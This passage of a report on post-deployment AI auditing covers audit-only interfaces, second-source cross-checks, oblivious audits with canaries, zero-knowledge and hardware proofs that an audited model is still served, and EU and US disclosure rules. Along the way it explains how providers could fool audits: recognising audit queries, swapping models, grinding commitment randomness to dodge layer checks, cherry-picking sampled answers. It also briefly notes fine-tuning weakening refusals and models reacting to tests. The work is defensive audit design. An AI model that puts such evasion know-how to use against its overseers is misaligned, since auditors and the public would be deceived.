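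| Richter and colleagues: one scored behaviour | Hundreds to thousands from each model | Under 5% false alarms over 4,000 prompts; almost 80% power on the least altered Llama copies | Depends on the tolerance; the strictest above zero was 0.0038 |
| Chauvin and colleagues: first tokens | 15 single tokens | 0.90 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 | One training step, 0.87 on the same scale |
| Kaplan: disposition | A few hundred from each model | 5% false alarms; 80% power at the stated threshold | 3 to 11 points on self-interest; 11 to 23 on harmful requests |

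### What a dedicated audit interface cannot prove

All four tests assume that the auditor and ordinary users get answers from the same system. But regulators often send queries through a separate interface that the provider builds for audits, so the provider knows which queries come from the regulator.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that answers from such an interface can't by themselves establish the provider's honesty. Suppose a lender must approve women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate at which it approves men. A set of answers that meets this rule could come from the system customers use or from something else. The auditor sees the same answers in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two. With ten times as many queries, the auditor would measure the interface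 more precisely but learn nothing more about the system customers use.

An audit through a dedicated interface still has some value. A failed audit is good evidence of a problem, because a provider has little reason to make its system look worse than it is. A pass is also accurate if the provider is honest, but it can't show whether the provider was honest.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* cites a real example from a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta gave special treatment to the advertisements that Japanese regulators were searching for, so the regulators saw too favourable a picture of scam advertising.

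### A second source

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose comparing the audit interface with a second source that the provider can't tailor to the auditor, such as decisions collected through the ordinary user interface. The two sources seldom match exactly, even when the provider is honest. For example, public records might give an applicant's name but not their sex, and guessing sex from names produces some errors. The auditor therefore has to know how many mismatches to expect from an honest provider.

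If p is the accuracy of the matching and γ is the share of answers that the provider has misrepresented, the expected rate of mismatches is:

mismatch rate = γ × p + (1 − γ) × (1 − p)

Suppose the matching is 94.2 per cent accurate and the auditor cross-checks 127 cases. An honest provider would produce about 7 mismatches on average and would reach 13 or more only about 3 per cent of the time, so the auditor could flag any provider with at least 13. A provider that misrepresented one answer in ten would produce about 19 mismatches on average and be flagged about 94 per cent of the time. If it misrepresented one in twenty, it would be flagged only slightly more than half the time.

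The figures for accuracy and cross-checks come from an experiment that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues ran on census data about adults' incomes. They report a 70 per cent chance of detection with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries. They also prove that the auditor must estimate the accuracy of the matching from independent data, such as a census. If the provider supplies that figure, the auditor cannot tell misrepresentation from ordinary error.

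Their model covers yes-or-no decisions, but an auditor could apply the same idea to a language model, for example by using Gao and colleagues' test to compare answers from the audit interface with answers from ordinary paid accounts. A difference would need explaining but would not prove deceit. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o behaved differently through the API and on the website, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI was misleading an auditor.

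### Queries the provider cannot single out

A second source helps only if the provider can't recognise the auditor's queries there either. If the queries look like ordinary use, the provider can't treat them differently without also treating its users differently. Many safety tests don't look like ordinary use. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how likely they were to come from a test. Kaplan found no sign that answers to the more test-like self-interest questions drifted more or less than answers to the others. But that result concerns how a model reacts to tests, so it doesn't rule out a provider treating test queries differently in order to pass.

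*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* instead proposes hiding from the provider which answers the auditor will use. The provider and the auditor first agree on a large pool of cases. The provider records an answer to every case and gives the auditor a short cryptographic digest of the answers, so the auditor can detect any later change to them. The auditor then picks a random subset and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading a database entry without revealing which one. Because the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will check, any misrepresentation has to extend across the whole pool, which gives the auditor more chances to find it.

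The digest fixes the answers but doesn't show which model produced them. To check that, the auditor includes some canaries, which are cases whose true answers the auditor already knows, for example from the public service. If the provider has falsified a share s of the pool, and each of k canaries has a probability q of going unrecognised, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × s)^k

If 10 per cent of the pool is falsified and each canary has an 80 per cent chance of going unrecognised, 5 canaries give a 34 per cent chance of detection and 20 give an 81 per cent chance.

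In calculations for credit, criminal-risk and hate-speech data, hiding the selection often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But even with 50 canaries, that chance stayed very low for the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up about 8 per cent of the cases. Retrieval took from about a millisecond to 3.6 seconds per query, depending on the size of the database.

These experiments used classifiers with yes-or-no outputs. A language model provider would have to generate an answer to every prompt in the pool, which takes more computation than classification. Since a language model's answers to the same prompt vary, the auditor would also need repeated samples and a statistical comparison for each canary.

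### Why flexible models are harder to audit

Even an accurate audit through an honest interface covers only the questions the auditor asked. How much the answers reveal about other questions depends on the kind of model. Suppose an auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above some income threshold. If the lender approves an applicant with €31,000 and refuses one with €30,000, the auditor knows the decision for almost every other income. Any later system that also uses an income threshold and gives those two answers must behave in nearly the same way.

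*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies what an audit guarantees if the provider later changes the model but keeps its answers to the audited questions the same. It proves that if the provider's type of model can fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions gives a better guarantee than picking them at random. Choosing questions carefully helps only when some answers rule out others, and with a model as flexible as a large neural network, they rule out nothing. In the paper's experiments on common models for tabular data, those with greater capacity to fit arbitrary data were harder to audit robustly.

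Random sampling remains a good way to measure the current model. About 770 questions for each of two groups are enough to estimate the gap in their approval rates to within 5 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence, however complex the model is. But repeating the same questions later can give the same result even if the model's answers to other questions have changed.

The theorem describes a worst case. Routine updates are not designed to preserve the model's answers to an auditor's questions, so a fixed set of questions should still detect many of these updates, as the repeated audits of GPT-4.1 and ChatGPT-5 did. An auditor can guard against the worst case by keeping some questions fixed and drawing others at random each time. The fixed questions make small changes easier to detect because both versions of the model answer the same items. The random questions test behaviour the provider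 could not have prepared for, but they need larger samples because differences between the questions add noise.

Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to seek more than black-box access. A cryptographic proof tied to the weights could show that the audited model produced a given answer, which comparing answers cannot do, however many match. Penalties could discourage changes that neither method detects.

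## Cryptographic and hardware proof that the audited model is in use

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can easily check that its weights are the ones an auditor tested. Providers of closed models don't share the weights, so their customers need other evidence that the audited model is in use. Cryptographic proofs can provide this without requiring much trust in anyone, but they are still far too slow for the largest language models. Secure hardware is much faster, but its users have to trust the chip's maker.

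### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If an auditor publishes the hash of the weights, anyone with a copy of the weights can hash it and check whether the two hashes match.

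A plain hash can give away a secret that is easy to guess. If a company secretly serves a copy of a popular open model, a rival could hash every popular open model and look for a match. A commitment prevents this by mixing a secret random number into the calculation. It must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, so that the provider can't later claim it stood for different weights (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*).

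The provider can also arrange the hashes to prove things about one part of the model at a time. It hashes each piece of the weights, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, called the Merkle root. With 1,024 pieces, ten further hashes are enough to show that a particular piece belongs to the model with that root.

A cryptographic commitment alone does not prove which model customers are using, because a provider could commit to the audited weights, store them and serve a different model.

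### Proving a calculation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party (the prover) convince another (the verifier) that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the provider is the prover, and it proves that the weights behind a given commitment produce a particular output from a particular input, while keeping the weights secret. An honest prover can always convince the verifier, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.

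To build such a proof, a program rewrites the model's calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, with rules that the numbers must satisfy. Other operations have to be checked indirectly. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) explains how to handle division. To show that 17 divided by 5, rounded down, is 3, the prover also supplies the remainder, 2. The rules then require that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 4. For functions such as exponentials, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table calculated in advance.

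Checking every rule directly would require the verifier to repeat the whole calculation and see the weights, so the prover encodes the numbers as polynomials and commits to them. If the prover has followed every rule, certain pairs of polynomials are identical, and the verifier tests this by comparing them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million or less can agree at no more than one million points. With about 10^76 points to choose from, the chance that they agree at a random point is below 1 in 10^70. The prover also adds random numbers to mask the weights in the values that the verifier sees.

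Most systems derive the random point by hashing the prover's own commitments, and the prover can't usefully control the result. The proof is then a small file that anyone can check later without contacting the provider.

Users still have to trust the proof software, which may have bugs. Some systems also need secret random numbers during setup, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system can use numbers that more than 75 participants generated together, which is safe if at least one of them was honest. A large quantum computer could break many current systems, though not those that rely only on hashes.

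### From the audit to a customer's answer

Luck and colleagues use the example of an insurance company that decides claims with a secret model. A sound version of the process would go like this:

1. The insurer publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. The auditor sends test cases. The insurer runs the model on them and proves how accurate the committed weights are.
3. If the model passes, the auditor signs the commitment and puts it on the audit certificate.
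4. A customer later submits a claim. The insurer returns its decision with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
5. The customer's software checks the proof and confirms that the commitment matches the certificate.

An auditor with direct access to the weights could test the model in the ordinary way and check that the commitment matches the weights. The insurer would then need zero-knowledge proofs only for its customers. If the weights are public, the proofs don't have to hide them, so the insurer can use simpler proofs that take less computation.

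An audit process that ends with a certificate doesn't show whether customers are served by the audited model, which is what matters most to them. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) call this the deployment integrity gap in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*. In their main example, a bank proves to an auditor that its approved model produced certain credit scores from approved data. The proof is valid even if the bank uses another model for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest closing the gap with secure hardware, signed public logs of which files the service loads, or a tamper-evident record of every answer.

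The customer also needs to know which commitment belongs to the audited model, because a provider could commit to an unaudited model and produce valid proofs about it. Someone the customer trusts, such as the auditor, therefore has to keep a public register of certified commitments.

### Committing before the test

Luck and colleagues found that many published schemes for cryptographic certification prove how a model behaves on the audit data but don't guarantee that it behaves the same way on new data. To fix this, the test data must be independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the provider has to commit to the weights before the auditor discloses any test questions, so the provider can't then adapt the model to the questions without breaking the commitment.

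Questions the auditor has disclosed are still a fair test of the committed model, because its weights can't change. An audit of a later version needs undisclosed questions, since the provider may have trained that version on the disclosed ones. An auditor with 5,000 private questions who discloses 1,000 at each audit can therefore examine five versions before having to write more.

The provider may worry that the auditor will choose questions to make the model fail. To address this, the auditor can publish a commitment to the questions before the provider commits to the weights. The auditor then can't change the questions after the weights are fixed, and the provider can't tune the weights to questions that are still hidden.

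### The models that researchers have proved

ZKAudit, a 2024 system from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, was an early attempt to apply these methods to modern neural networks. The provider first proves that it obtained the committed weights by training on a committed data set. It can then prove the result of any calculation on the weights and data, such as whether the training set contains a certain photograph. This process reveals the model's architecture but not the data or weights.

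The researchers tested an image classifier, MobileNet v2, and a small film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision. Each extra bit of precision nearly doubled the time. Verifying the proof took about 10 milliseconds. The researchers estimated that checking a set of 1,020 flower photographs for copyright problems would cost $108 in computing, and that checking whether the recommender ranked a film suspiciously low would cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision required.

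Scaramuzza and colleagues timed proofs of single answers rather than training steps. Their smallest model, with 110 parameters, normally answers in 4.7 microseconds. Proving the answer with one of their two tools took about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long. Proving an answer from their largest model, a version of MobileNet v2 with 3.5 million parameters, took 7.8 seconds.

A version with 415,000 parameters took just as long, because the software pads each calculation up to a fixed size and all the versions tested ended up at the same size. A much larger model would need a larger size and more time. Each timing also comes from a single run.

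*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves a language model's computation one layer at a time. Most language models are a stack of similar layers. The provider commits to the output of every layer, and each proof shows that a layer turned one committed output into the next using the committed weights. This stops the provider from combining layers from different runs. Several computers can also work on the proofs at the same time.

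| Study | What the provider proves | Proving time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | One training step on one image, MobileNet v2 | 47.5 to 328 s | About 10 ms |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | One training step on one example, film recommender | 3.2 to 24 s | About 6 ms |
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | One answer, 110 parameters | 0.4 to 0.6 s | 0.16 to 0.33 s |
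| Scaramuzza and colleagues | One answer, 7,800 parameters | 0.7 s | 0.15 s |
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | One answer, 415,000 to 3.5 million parameters | 7.7 to 7.9 s | Not reported |
| Wang | One block of a language model, width 128 | 94 s | Not reported separately |
| Wang | The attention step alone, width 256 | 184 s | 3.4 s |

The width of a language model is how many numbers represent each token inside it. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a width of 768, 12 blocks and 124 million parameters. Wang expects a proof for GPT-2 Small to take about 14 minutes with the blocks processed one after another, or 2 minutes with 12 graphics processors. These times are projections because Wang's computer ran out of memory on a full block of width 256.

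The verification times are also uncertain. For an attention step of width 256, Wang's appendix gives 25 milliseconds rather than 3.4 seconds. The shorter time comes from a different prototype and computer, and Wang warns against comparing the two sets of figures. A processor about twice as fast can't account for a more than hundredfold difference.

Other systems have produced proofs for all of GPT-2. According to Wang, ZKML took 67 minutes and zkGPT took 21.8 seconds. The paper gives zkLLM's time as 15.8 seconds in one place and 15 minutes in another. NanoZK would therefore probably be slower than the fastest of them. Its main advantage is that an auditor can store and check each layer's proof separately.

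Leading developers don't publish the sizes of their current models, but GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as GPT-2 Small. If proving time grew in proportion to size, zkGPT's 21.8 seconds would become about eight and a half hours for a single pass through the model. Wang compares systems only on GPT-2, so some may handle larger models, but a proof for every chat message is clearly a long way off. Wang proposes NanoZK for medical, legal and regulatory decisions, where waiting a few minutes is acceptable, and for checking records afterwards.

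Brundage and colleagues similarly judged in January 2026 that the two highest of their four levels of audit assurance were not yet technically feasible.

### Checking only some layers or some answers

An auditor can save time by checking only a random selection of layers. Wang gives the chance of catching a provider that has tampered with one layer:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − layers checked ÷ total layers)^number of runs

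Suppose one of a model's 32 layers has been altered and the auditor checks 8 layers at random in each run. Each run has a one-in-four chance of including the altered layer. Over ten runs, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94 per cent. The auditor needs 17 runs to reach 99 per cent.

Ten such runs involve 80 layer checks, whereas checking all 32 layers of one answer would have caught the same tampering almost with certainty. The partial check suits an auditor who wants to check some layers of many answers and expects the provider to alter the same layer every time. If the provider tampers with only one of the ten answers, the chance of catching it is still 25 per cent.

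More extensive changes are easier to catch. If four layers are altered, a single run has a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Replacing the whole model changes every layer, so the first check reveals it.

The auditor must draw the layers to check after the provider has committed to the output of every layer. A provider that knew the selection in advance could run those 8 layers correctly and tamper with the other 24. Always checking the layers that matter most is risky for the same reason. Wang ranked layers by how strongly changes to them affect the model's answers. Checking the top half of this ranking covered 9.6 percentage points more of the model's total sensitivity than checking a random half, averaged over three small language models. But the provider has the weights, so it could calculate the same ranking and tamper with layers lower down the list.

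Wang suggests using a hash of the provider's commitments to select the layers to check, so that nobody has to trust a person to choose them. This seems unsafe when the auditor checks so few layers. Each commitment contains a random number that the provider picks, so a cheating provider could try new numbers until the selection missed the altered layer. If the auditor checks 8 of 32 layers, this would take between one and two attempts on average. The auditor should instead draw the layers itself or use a public source of random numbers released after the provider has made its commitments.

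An auditor can also ask for full proofs of only some answers. In tests by Scaramuzza and colleagues, proving one in 100 answers from their smallest model reduced the average proving time per answer from 594 milliseconds to 5.7 milliseconds. The provider records the other answers in a chain of hashes so that it can't rewrite them afterwards. It has to record its answers before it learns which ones it must prove.

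This method is good at catching frequent substitution but slow to catch rare substitution. Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model for 1 per cent of its answers and the auditor demands proof of a random 1 per cent. On average, one answer in 10,000 is both substituted and checked, so the provider must give about 30,000 answers before the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of catching a substitution. The provider can't prove that the audited model produced a substituted answer, so the auditor should treat a missing proof as a failure.

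Scaramuzza and colleagues also describe Priveri, a system in which several organisations jointly run a language model without any of them seeing all the data. The organisations mix in test inputs at random positions to detect a substituted model, rather than producing a cryptographic proof of each answer. Priveri works only if they don't collude. Producing one token with the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B took 22.1 seconds. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take almost two hours.

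### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which even the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of what it is running. A customer could use it as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and publishes a certificate that lets others recognise its signatures.
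2. The provider loads its serving software into the protected area. The chip hashes the software as it loads, and the software hashes the weights.
3. The customer's computer sends a new random number.
4. The chip signs a statement containing the hashes, the random number and a public key for an encrypted connection.
5. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those on the audit certificate.
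6. If they match, it sends the request over the encrypted connection, which only the attested program can read.

The random number stops the provider from reusing an old attestation, and the encrypted connection stops it from showing one machine's attestation while answering from another. Each customer's software has to perform these checks itself, because if only the auditor does, the provider could keep one attested machine for the auditor and use other machines for everyone else.

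The calculation can run at close to normal speed. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite two earlier systems, Slalom and Occlumency, that took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as unprotected models. Both figures come from image-recognition networks that are more than ten years old. The first generation of Intel's protected areas held at most 256 megabytes, while a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Part of the measured slowdown came from moving data in and out of this limited space. Newer chips have largely removed the limit, but these measurements don't show how much attestation would slow down a large language model.

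In return for this speed, customers have to trust the manufacturer, which could certify a false key, either deliberately or because someone had broken into its systems. A bug in the chip's internal code could also let the operator alter a protected program, and attackers can sometimes work out secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

Physical security is a particular problem because the provider usually controls the building where the chips are. Customers of ordinary cloud computing mostly worry about outsiders or a dishonest employee, but in an audit the suspect is the provider itself, which may have months alone with the hardware. If it extracted a single signing key, it could sign false statements on an ordinary computer until the manufacturer cancelled the key. Auditors could reduce this risk by requiring that the machines run in someone else's data centre, or by sealing and inspecting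 them.

Attestation can cover more of the serving stack than current proofs do. If the safety filter and system prompt are inside the protected area, the chip can include them in the hashes, so loosening the filter would produce a mismatch. But a hash only identifies a program, and an auditor can't tell from it what the program does. A program that downloads its filter threshold after starting would have the same hash whatever the threshold was. The auditor therefore has to read the serving software and confirm that nobody can change the important settings from outside.

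A provider could also combine the two methods, using hardware to attest every answer and adding cryptographic proofs for a small random sample. A stolen signing key alone would then not be enough to hide a model substitution for long.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof about the weights does not cover a filter outside the commitment. If Alder's provider loosened its filter, as in the earlier example, every proof would still be valid. The provider could also commit to the filter and prove each of the filter's decisions, but this would require more computation.

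The system prompt is part of the model's input, so whether a proof covers it depends on what the provider discloses. Wang's system lets the provider keep the input secret and publish only a commitment to it. The provider could add an instruction to the customer's text and still produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the certificate could include a commitment to the audited system prompt, and each proof could show that the input was that prompt followed by the customer's exact text. A proof can also show that the model read a certain web page, but not that the page was safe to read.

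Routing is easier to detect. If the service sends a request to a different model, it can't prove that the certified weights produced the answer. A service that openly uses two models would need a certificate for each.

Another gap is that Wang's proofs cover only models that always choose the most likely next word, whereas most chatbots choose partly at random. With random choice, an insurer could run the certified model on the same claim several times, keep the one answer that rejected the claim, and prove that the model produced that answer. To prevent this, the insurer would have to commit to its random numbers before seeing the claim.

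The model in the proof may also differ slightly from the one in normal use, because proof systems work with whole numbers and ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that converting a model to whole numbers can introduce relative errors of up to 0.1 per cent. Wang found almost no effect on how well models predict ordinary text, but Kadadekar showed in experiments that text quality is a poor guide to whether a model still refuses harmful requests. The auditor should therefore test the converted version, and the provider should use it to answer customers.

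Proof that the audited model is still in use cannot make up for a poor audit. If the auditor never tested for sycophancy, for example, the proof gives no information about whether the model is sycophantic.

Harmless changes also break the match. In Scaramuzza and colleagues' system, recompiling the model or recalibrating its numbers changes the commitment, even if the answers stay the same. Alder's retraining for better French would also fail the check, although it didn't affect refusals. A provider that fixes small faults every week would have to seek a new certificate each time or leave the faults unfixed.

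Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' proofs of training start from random weights or a public model, but a provider could in principle start from the audited weights and prove that the new ones came from further training on a committed data set. The auditor could then ask for proof that the data contained, for instance, no instructions for making weapons. The auditor would still have to test the new model, because in the fine-tuning experiments the topic of the training data was a poor guide to its effect on safety.

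## What laws, contracts and developers' policies require to be disclosed

Customers can get cryptographic or hardware proofs only if the provider agrees to supply them. Otherwise, they depend on what the provider must disclose by law or has promised to disclose. Laws already in force require the largest developers to report on new and heavily modified models, but mostly let the developer decide which changes count. The European Union's requirement that changed high-risk systems be reassessed has no practical effect until December 2027. Standard contracts let providers change a model when they like.

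### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 43 of the Act requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification" to the system.

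The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has gone on sale or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by planning changes in advance. For example, if it documents from the start that it will retrain a hiring tool every month within stated error limits, the monthly retraining is not a substantial modification. Medical device regulators already approve change plans of this kind.

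The European Commission's explanatory *Recital 128* is broader. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change, such as a new operating system, "may affect" compliance. Recitals guide courts but do not create duties, so a provider could argue that a change is not substantial if it might have affected compliance but did not. To make that argument honestly, the provider would need to have tested the changed system.

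CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, shows how hard the line is to draw. It imagines a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, and adds analysis of applicants' videos, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are less clear:

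- The retailer retrains the tool on the past year's applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- The retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist in the tool's settings, so no code or training data changes.
- The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes a lot.

Whether each of these changes requires reassessment depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write that first assessment. A very broad one could spare a provider from reassessing changes that nobody has tested, unless the authorities require evidence for each planned change.

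A change to one AI system can also make another less reliable. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses an AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses those estimates to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The vendor of the first system makes a planned update that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was validated on and may perform worse, which its own certificate does not show.

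In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance on these questions. Its general guide to product rules lets a manufacturer doing a new assessment keep earlier test results for aspects that a modification does not affect. Like Srivastava's proposal, this works only if someone knows which parts affect which results.

For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider does the new assessment itself, without a third-party auditor. Some biometric systems, such as face recognition, need assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority. Annex VII of the Act requires the provider to tell that body about any planned change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. This is the Act's clearest duty to inform an auditor, but it applies to few AI systems.

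These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation that the European Union adopted in 2026 left the definition of substantial modification unchanged but postponed the requirements that an assessment checks until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on sale by those dates can generally continue without an assessment until their provider makes a significant change to the design, which gives the provider a reason to describe its changes as insignificant. A provider that breaks the rules will face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

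### General-purpose models in the EU

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission (2025) treats everything the original provider does to a model after its main training run, including fine-tuning and quantisation, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Legally, a heavily retrained model can therefore still be the same model, even if its old test results no longer hold. The provider must keep the documentation up to date, and providers of the most capable models must also keep assessing the models' risks.

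A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risks. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold for a model in the highest-risk class is a third of 10^25 operations.

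Most changes that worry auditors fall far below this threshold. The medical fine-tuning in *SafeTune*, which weakened a Llama model's refusals, used 8,000 conversations. Meta reports training the original model on up to 9 trillion tokens. For a given model, computing power grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so if each conversation had 500 tokens, using a third of the original computing power would take about 6 billion conversations. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the threshold and that it set the threshold mainly with the future in mind. The threshold is meant to decide who has a provider's duties, and it would be a very poor test of whether an audit result still holds.

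According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with the same maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

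#### Model reports and outside evaluators

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains more specific rules on changed models. Providers of the most capable models can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

Each signatory gives the EU's AI Office a model report, which describes the model and explains why its risks are acceptable. The report must also state foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would stop being true. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to include a similar statement of validity conditions.

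The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined the explanation. Examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident, or evidence that the original tests were less informative than they seemed. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

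This is the strongest general rule on changed models now in force, because it has both a materiality test and a deadline. Its main weakness is that the provider decides whether its own explanation still holds. The AI Office can challenge that decision, but it may not learn of a change the provider considers minor until the next six-monthly update.

Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test for the most serious risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exemptions: the provider has shown that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The first matters most for updates because it could spare a provider from repeating an audit after a trivial change. But the fine-tuning experiments show that two versions with similar abilities can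 differ greatly in what they refuse.

Evaluators should receive deep access, which can include the model's internal activity, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Results for that version would still hold if the developer changed the safety filter, but they would provide little evidence of how well the new filter protects the public.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission's powers from August 2026 include requests for information, access to models and recalls. Access may turn out to matter more than fines here, since it would let officials compare the model in use with the one in the report.

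### State and city laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their tests for catastrophic risk in the report and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

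SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new report. The law does not define the term itself. Companies can therefore set different rules, and outsiders can hold each company to the rule it published. But a developer can write a rule that few of its updates would meet.

SB 53 does not require a new audit. A developer meets its reporting duty if it publishes a report on time and admits in it that no outsider tested the modified version. The law also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that knowingly weakened its safeguards and kept citing an old test of them could therefore violate this prohibition, even if it had decided that the modification was not substantial.

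The deadline is firmer for edits to the framework itself. A large developer must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. This requirement addresses the undisclosed policy edits studied in *Silent Revision*, but again only if the developer accepts that the edit was material. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much of the approach of California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The maximum penalty under the RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Customers can learn from an incident report that an audit missed something, but the harm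 may have happened by then.

Two California bills, neither of which became law in 2025, address auditing more directly. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let the state license private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have to specify how long its certificates last and set technical thresholds for when an update requires renewed certification. No current California law has an outside body decide in advance which changes void a certificate. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would set standards for their independence. It deals more with who may audit than with when an audit expires.

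New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, lets an employer use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the tool's "distribution date", which the city's rules define as the date when the employer began using the tool. An update need not change this date, so the date doesn't reliably link the audit to a version of the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts separately.

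A yearly deadline is easy to enforce because an official only has to compare two dates. But updating the tool during the year doesn't void the audit, and an employer may have to pay for a new audit even if the tool hasn't changed.

### Notice periods and contracts

Customers could fill some of these gaps by contract. Facchini reviewed six firms' public documentation, policies and terms of use to see what the firms promise.

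The firms were OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models Facchini used. Facchini accessed all the pages on 29 October 2026 and coded 43 passages from them.

| Firm | Minimum notice stated before a model is withdrawn | Notice given for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
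| Mistral | 6 months; 1 month for models not yet generally available | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No withdrawal to compare |
| Google | None for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirecting a name | DeepSeek V3.1: only the removal date is known |

Stated notice for generally available models thus ranged from none to six months. Facchini could compare stated notice with actual notice in only two cases, and in both the provider gave half of what it had stated. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason. Two cases are too few to show how often providers give less notice than they state.

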